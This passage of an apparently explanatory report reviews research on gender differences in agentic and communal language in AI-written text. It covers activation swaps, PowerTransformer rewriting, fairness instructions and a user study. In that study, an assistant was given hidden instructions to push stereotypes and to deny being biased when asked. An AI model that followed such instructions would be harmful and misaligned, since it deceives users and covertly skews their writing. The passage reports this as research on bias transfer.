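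A simple classifier identified from the activations whether the prompt mentioned a daughter or a son, with at least 99.75 percent accuracy in each of the three layers. This is unsurprising, since the prompt states the child's gender. The result shows that those layers contain this information, but not that it affects the wording of the story.

To test that, the researchers altered the activations:

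1. Run a prompt for a son and record the activation at the last position of the prompt.
2. Run the matching prompt for a daughter and replace its activation at that position with the recorded one.
3. Let the model write the story and count the agentic and communal words.
4. Compare the result with stories written after a random change of the same size, because any disturbance might affect the wording.

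They also did the reverse, inserting the activation from a prompt for a daughter into a prompt for a son. For each layer, they collected 2,880 stories across 96 combinations of country and narrator.

Without any alteration, Llama's stories for sons had 4.83 more agentic words and 8.99 fewer communal words per 1,000 than its stories for daughters. Inserting a son's activation into a daughter's prompt had no reliable effect, though it should have made her story more agentic and less communal if that activation controlled the difference. None of the 12 comparisons with random changes was significant, and only four of the differences went in the expected direction. The margins of error are narrow enough to rule out a complete reversal of either gap, but not a small shift.

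The failure probably reflects the method more than the model. The swap changed only one position in one layer. The word that identified the child was still in the prompt, so the model could use it again when writing each word of the story. Replacing the activations at that word, or at all positions, would be a stronger test. Muthukumarana and colleagues likewise caution that the effect may depend on other layers, other positions or a combination of them.

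## Rewriting, fairness instructions and biased writing assistants, from 2020

Swapping activations inside a model did not close the gap in bedtime stories. Other researchers have tried to correct the text itself, by rewriting it or by telling the model to be fair. Both approaches are difficult because the bias is a difference between groups, while a correction changes one text at a time, usually without comparing it with the others.

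### How PowerTransformer rewrites a sentence

Ma, Sap and colleagues (2020), in *PowerTransformer*, built a program that gives the subject of a sentence more or less agency. They wanted it to turn "Mey daydreamed about being a doctor" into something like "Mey pursued her dream to be a doctor". No collection of such before-and-after pairs existed, so the program had to learn from ordinary sentences:

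1. Look up the sentence's verbs in the 2017 agency lexicon and give the sentence the level (high, moderate or low) that most of them have.
2. Replace the verbs of that level with a placeholder.
3. Train a language model to rebuild the original sentence from the masked one and a marker stating its level. The model learns which verbs fit the gap at each level.
4. Also train it on paraphrases from film and television subtitles, so that it learns to change more than the verb.
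5. To rewrite a new sentence, mask its verbs and state the level wanted instead of the original level.
6. As the model picks each word, raise the scores of verbs that have the wanted level.

In the last step, the program adds 5 to the score of every such verb. A word's probability is proportional to e^score, so this multiplies the verb's probability relative to words that get no bonus by e^5, or about 148. The program was built on the first GPT, from 2018.

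The full program reached the requested level of agency in 89 percent of development sentences, compared with 77 percent without the bonus and 30 percent with neither the bonus nor the rebuilding exercise. These figures overstate the program's success, because the lexicon that scored the output was also the one the program used to pick its verbs. But human judges also thought it was better than the rival programs at reaching the requested level.

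| Original | Request | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Darla wanted a soft drink. | more agency | Darla ordered a soft drink. |
| Clint paused on the trail. | more agency | Clint walked on the trail heading down. |
| Allie was failing science class. | more agency | Allie was taking science class. |
| After the party I headed home. | less agency | After the party I stayed home. |

All four rewrites change what happened. Ma and colleagues partly intended this, since a faithful paraphrase of a passive portrayal would still be passive. A novelist can decide that Clint keeps walking, but Allie's trouble at school may have been the point of her story, and in a biography the same edit would be false. The program's rewrites scored 0.96 on average on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, so the measure seems only slightly sensitive to such changes.

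### Heroines who overtake the heroes

Ma and colleagues then tried the program on the scene descriptions in 767 film scripts. They rewrote only the sentences about female characters, always asking for high agency, and used logistic regression to measure how strongly the verbs were associated with a character's gender. A positive coefficient in the table means verbs of that kind were more typical of male characters.

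| Verbs | Original scripts | Rewritten scripts |
|---|---|---|
| High agency | 1.2 | −62.6 |
| Low agency | −0.3 | 8.7 |

The aim was to bring women's agency closer to men's, but the rewriting reversed the gap. Ma and colleagues present the reversal as a success, but it looks more like an overshoot. The method rewrote every sentence about a woman to give her more agency and left the men's sentences alone, so it had no way to stop when the two were equal. A coefficient of −62.6 is so extreme that, for characters with similar amounts of text, it must have been almost possible to tell from the verbs which ones were women. Someone who wanted equal averages could rewrite only enough of the women's sentences to match the men's average.

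The rewriting also did not change how many of the characters were women or how often women appeared. Women made up 32 percent of the characters, and the average woman appeared in 27 passages of description, compared with 34 for the average man.

### Changing agency and power together

Despite its name, PowerTransformer controls agency but not power. Mina, who amused the duke in the invented story, already has high agency, and raising it further could leave her just as busy pleasing him. In *To Prefer or to Choose?*, Stahl, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2022) therefore built a version that takes separate targets for agency and power. It finds verbs close in meaning to the original from a list of 8,751. A classifier then estimates how much agency and power each candidate would convey in that sentence, and the program favours those that match both targets. In their example, "Hanna prefers to work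 on her terms" becomes "Hanna chooses to work on her terms".

They compared it with PowerTransformer on sentences from film summaries. Six people also ranked, from 1 (best) to 3, the outputs of these two programs and a variant that looked up agency and power in the lexicon instead of using the classifier.

| Measure | PowerTransformer | New program | Variant without classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
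| Requested agency, by lexicon | 54.4% | 44.8% | 46.4% |
| Requested power, by lexicon | 35.3% | 48.4% | 49.5% |
| Average rank for agency | 1.96 | 1.67 | 1.74 |
| Average rank for power | 1.99 | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| Average rank for keeping the meaning | 2.15 | 1.69 | 1.73 |

The lexicon scores for agency don't match the readers' judgements, perhaps because many verbs are missing from the lexicon and so go unscored. The readers' judgements deserve more weight. But readers liked the variant nearly as much as the full program, so most of the improvement probably came from choosing verbs of similar meaning and from a larger training set, rather than from judging verbs in context. The comparison on power also puts PowerTransformer at a slight disadvantage, because it has no separate control for power.

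A verb can meet its targets for agency and power and still distort the story. In one example, Johnny is enraged by the way Joe and Jake treat Ginny, and the program had to fill in a masked verb for what he does to them, with high agency and high power. It made him "defend them", which meets both targets but has Johnny siding with the people who enraged him. Stahl and colleagues warn that the method could make a victim look like a perpetrator, and recommend that a person check any text meant for human readers. Their main purpose was to produce balanced training data for other models, but they did not test whether a model trained on it would be less biased.

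### Asking for no bias

Most users of a chat model would try the simpler approach of asking it to avoid bias. Wan and Chang tested this on their benchmark by ending each prompt with a request to "ensure that you display no biases in language agency across gender or race".

With the fairness instruction, the variance between men and women in GPT-3.5's recommendation letters fell from 40.99 to 3.15, while the variance between racial groups rose from 13.57 to 51.36. These figures come from the paper's May 2025 revision, which compares the same 96 prompts with and without the instruction. An earlier version used starting values of 43.56 for gender and 8.02 for race, from the full set of 2,400 letters. This overstated the increase for race, which is large in both versions.

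The table gives the averages for the eight groups with and without the instruction. The figures without it come from the full set, so small changes mean little.

| Letter for | Agentic sentences, no instruction | Agentic sentences, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 59.9% | 54.1% |
| White woman | 55.1% | 54.5% |
| Black man | 56.7% | 56.2% |
| Black woman | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| Hispanic man | 57.6% | 52.1% |
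| Hispanic woman | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Asian man | 57.4% | 50.2% |
| Asian woman | 52.6% | 44.6% |

Without the fairness instruction, letters for men had a higher share of agentic sentences than letters for women in every racial group, by between 4 and 5 points. With it, Asian men led Asian women by nearly 6 points and Hispanic women led Hispanic men by 4. These opposite gaps cancel out in the overall averages for men and women, so a variance calculated from those averages doesn't reflect them. The rise in racial variance comes almost entirely from the letters for Asian people. With the instruction, letters for Asian women had a lower share of agentic sentences than those for any group had without it.

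Chance may explain part of this, because 96 prompts spread evenly give only 12 for each group, and a few names or occupations could shift an average. But the results for other texts are just as erratic. In GPT-3.5's reviews of professors, men had led before the instruction was added, but with it White women led White men by 8 points and Black women led Black men by 5. In its biographies, the lead of Black men over Black women grew from about 2 points to 9. Mistral's reviews favoured men more strongly than before, while Llama 3's reviews improved on both race and gender. Wan and Chang call the method unstable in their published abstract, which fits these results better than saying that it makes bias worse.

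Fairness instructions are likely to have unstable effects because a model writing a letter for one Asian chef does not have access to the other letters and cannot check whether they are equal. It can write as if the prompt had not mentioned race or gender, or it can guess which way to compensate and by how much. "Language agency" is also a researcher's term, and a small model may not reliably identify what it rules out.

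In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Model*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used two standard sets of test questions about stereotypes and found that a small Llama 2 chat model wrongly labelled more than 90 percent of unbiased material as biased. They conclude that debiasing a model through prompts is often superficial. Newer models may judge bias better than Llama 2, but none of these results shows that they do.

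### Turning communal sentences into agentic ones

Wan and Chang propose an alternative called mitigation via selective rewrite. The model writes the text as usual, and their agency classifier labels each sentence agentic or communal. The model then receives the text and labels, with instructions to make communal phrases more agentic. Sentences labelled agentic stay as they are. Wan and Chang report that this reduces disparities more effectively and reliably than the fairness instruction.

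The reliability owes something to arithmetic. Suppose 60 percent of the sentences about men are agentic and 50 percent of those about women. If the rewriting converts 70 percent of the communal sentences in both, the shares rise to 88 and 85 percent:

men: 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 88

women: 50 + 0.7 × 50 = 85

The lead shrinks from 10 points to 3, and the variance falls from 200 to 18, even though the method treats men and women identically. If it converted every communal sentence, the variance would be zero. The method also works without a definition of fairness, which is an advantage over an instruction that leaves fairness undefined. But the classifier that scores the result also chose which sentences to change, so human readers might see a smaller improvement.

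A more serious objection is that the method treats all communal praise as a defect to remove, in letters for men as well as women, although some of it is relevant. A letter for a nurse, teacher or surgeon ought to mention kindness if the referee has seen it. Communal letters did get lower ratings in Madera and colleagues' study, but a writer could address that by adding achievements instead of deleting warmth.

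The method can also add achievements that the original text doesn't support. The prompt includes a model answer about a lawyer called Jenny, who is "always warm and helpful to all her coworkers". The edited version credits her with constructive contributions and great leadership of her team, although the original doesn't say that she led anyone. In the invented hospital letter, Clara supported her colleagues through a change, and the same edit might say that she led them through it. That would correct an injustice if she did lead them, but otherwise the referee would be signing a false statement. The classifier can't be used to determine which is true, so someone who knows the facts has to decide.

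### Students with a neutral or a biased assistant

Many people write with a chat model's help, and they could filter out its stereotypes or pass them on. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 123 undergraduates, each of whom wrote a career plan for the man or woman in a short biography. Forty students worked without AI, 41 had a neutral assistant and 42 had a biased one. Both assistants were Llama 3.3 70B with different hidden instructions, and students who had one were required to send it at least three messages.

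The instructions for the biased assistant described men as naturally driven and suited to leadership, and women as naturally warm and suited to collaborative roles. They also told it to suggest stereotyped jobs and to deny being biased if asked. When it wrote plans by itself, 63.1 percent of the sentences about men were agentic, compared with 28.8 percent of those about women. The neutral assistant was instructed to avoid stereotypes, so it did not show the model's default behavior either.

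The table gives the average share of agentic sentences in the students' plans, from 0 to 1.

| Condition | Plans for men | Plans for women | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 0.013 to 0.227 |
| Neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | −0.054 to 0.122 |
| Biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 0.150 to 0.330 |

The wide gap with the biased assistant came from the plans for women. These scored 15 points lower on agency than plans written without AI, a significant drop (p = 0.037), while the plans for men scored only 3 points lower. The plans the assistant wrote alone showed the same pattern. For women, the agency score of students' plans moved a little less than halfway from the unaided score to the assistant's own, so the students resisted, or at least diluted, some of the bias.

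Hossain and colleagues say that the gap was significantly larger with the biased assistant than with the neutral assistant or no AI. Their overall test shows that the gap depended on the condition (p = 0.014), but it does not compare individual pairs of conditions. A rough calculation from the published averages gives p ≈ 0.001 for biased against neutral and p ≈ 0.09 for biased against no AI. The evidence that the assistant lowered agency in plans for women is therefore stronger than the evidence that it widened the gap students showed without AI.

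Job recommendations shifted in the same direction. Hossain and colleagues counted how often students recommended a job in which more than 60 percent of American workers share the gender of the person the plan was for. This happened in 71 percent of plans with the biased assistant, 45 percent without AI and 39 percent with the neutral assistant. Students recommended a mostly female occupation in 70 percent of plans for women with the biased assistant and 15 percent with the neutral one. With the neutral assistant, they recommended male-dominated jobs about equally often to men (62 percent) and women (60 percent).

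No student reported noticing anything unusual about the suggestions, and those with the biased assistant rated its influence on their writing slightly lower than those with the neutral one did. The experiment doesn't show that students unknowingly internalized stereotypes, as Hossain and colleagues suggest they can. Both groups rated the AI's influence at about 4 out of 5, or "quite a bit", so many students may simply have kept its sentences. Testing whether they had absorbed anything would require asking them to write another plan without help.

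The biased assistant was also far more biased than ordinary models appear to be, so the experiment doesn't measure how much bias students pick up from a chatbot with its usual settings. It does show how a hidden instruction can affect other people's writing, which matters because companies write such instructions and users don't see them. An earlier experiment with German peer reviews (Wambsganss and colleagues, 2023) found no transfer of bias, but according to Hossain and colleagues, its assistant had no measurable bias to transfer.

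### Why one instruction misfired and the other did not

With Wan and Chang's fairness instruction, GPT-3.5 wrote letters with 53.1 percent agentic sentences for men and 52.0 percent for women. This gap is even smaller than the one in the plans written by Hossain and colleagues' neutral assistant, which was told to avoid stereotypes and wrote almost equally agentic plans for men and women. The fairness instruction did make several disparities worse, but this appeared only when the results were broken down by race and gender together. Hossain and colleagues did not vary race, so their neutral assistant might also have differences that their study could not detect.

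The tasks also differed, which probably matters more than the wording. Each biography that Hossain and colleagues supplied contained two agentic and two communal experiences, so the model could follow the instruction by using what was there. Wan and Chang's prompts left the model to invent a career. A model can follow an instruction to rely on a person's experience within a single text, provided the text describes some, but an instruction to show no bias across groups refers to other texts that the model never sees. The larger model that Hossain and colleagues used may also follow instructions better.

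It is uncertain whether the neutral instruction helped. Hossain and colleagues did not test the model with the biographies but no instruction about gender, and it might have written equally agentic plans for men and women anyway. The students without AI can't replace that test, because their gap reflects their own writing, not the model's. The difference between their gap and the gap among students with the neutral assistant could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24 by the same rough calculation). Nearly all of that difference came from less agentic plans for men, not more agentic plans for women.

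### Stories written with predictive text

The students showed a gap even without help, which suggests a limit to what a better model can achieve, since people have their own stereotypes. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026) studied people who wrote stories with predictive text, which suggests words as they type. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, stereotypical suggestions made the stories more stereotyped, but suggestions that went against the stereotype did not remove the writers' own tendencies.

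Baumler and Daumé also compared how communal the male and female characters were in three story scenarios. The difference was significant in two scenarios with suggestions and in none without them. But there were more than four times as many stories with suggestions, so those tests could detect smaller differences, and the results don't show that the suggestions caused the difference. The table converts the published t values into standard deviations, assuming equal numbers of male and female characters.

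| Scenario | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.34 (p = 0.30) | 0.19 (p = 0.20) |
| Teacher | 0.57 (p = 0.06) | 0.38 (p = 0.004) |
| Town hall | 0.42 (p = 0.19) | 0.42 (p = 0.001) |

The differences were no larger when writers had suggestions than when they didn't. This comparison combines stereotypical and anti-stereotypical suggestions, whose effects could partly offset each other, so it provides little evidence about either kind. The result is still consistent with much of the difference coming from the writers.

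People are sometimes easier to influence. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 participants looked at photographs of strangers and chose traits that fitted their first impressions. They chose first alone and then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped. Recommendations that went against the stereotypes reversed the bias, but this influence spread less well. It spread better when participants saw a description of the person that GPT-3.5 had written around the chosen traits than when they saw only the traits.

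The results may differ from those for the co-written stories because participants here had less to decide. In the first two of these experiments, people picked two traits from a list of six, with the AI's choices already highlighted, and they knew nothing about the stranger except a face. A story writer who ignores one suggested word still has to decide the whole plot. Changing "helped" to "led" in one sentence will not make a heroine the leader if the writer, composing the next paragraph alone, has her assist someone else again.
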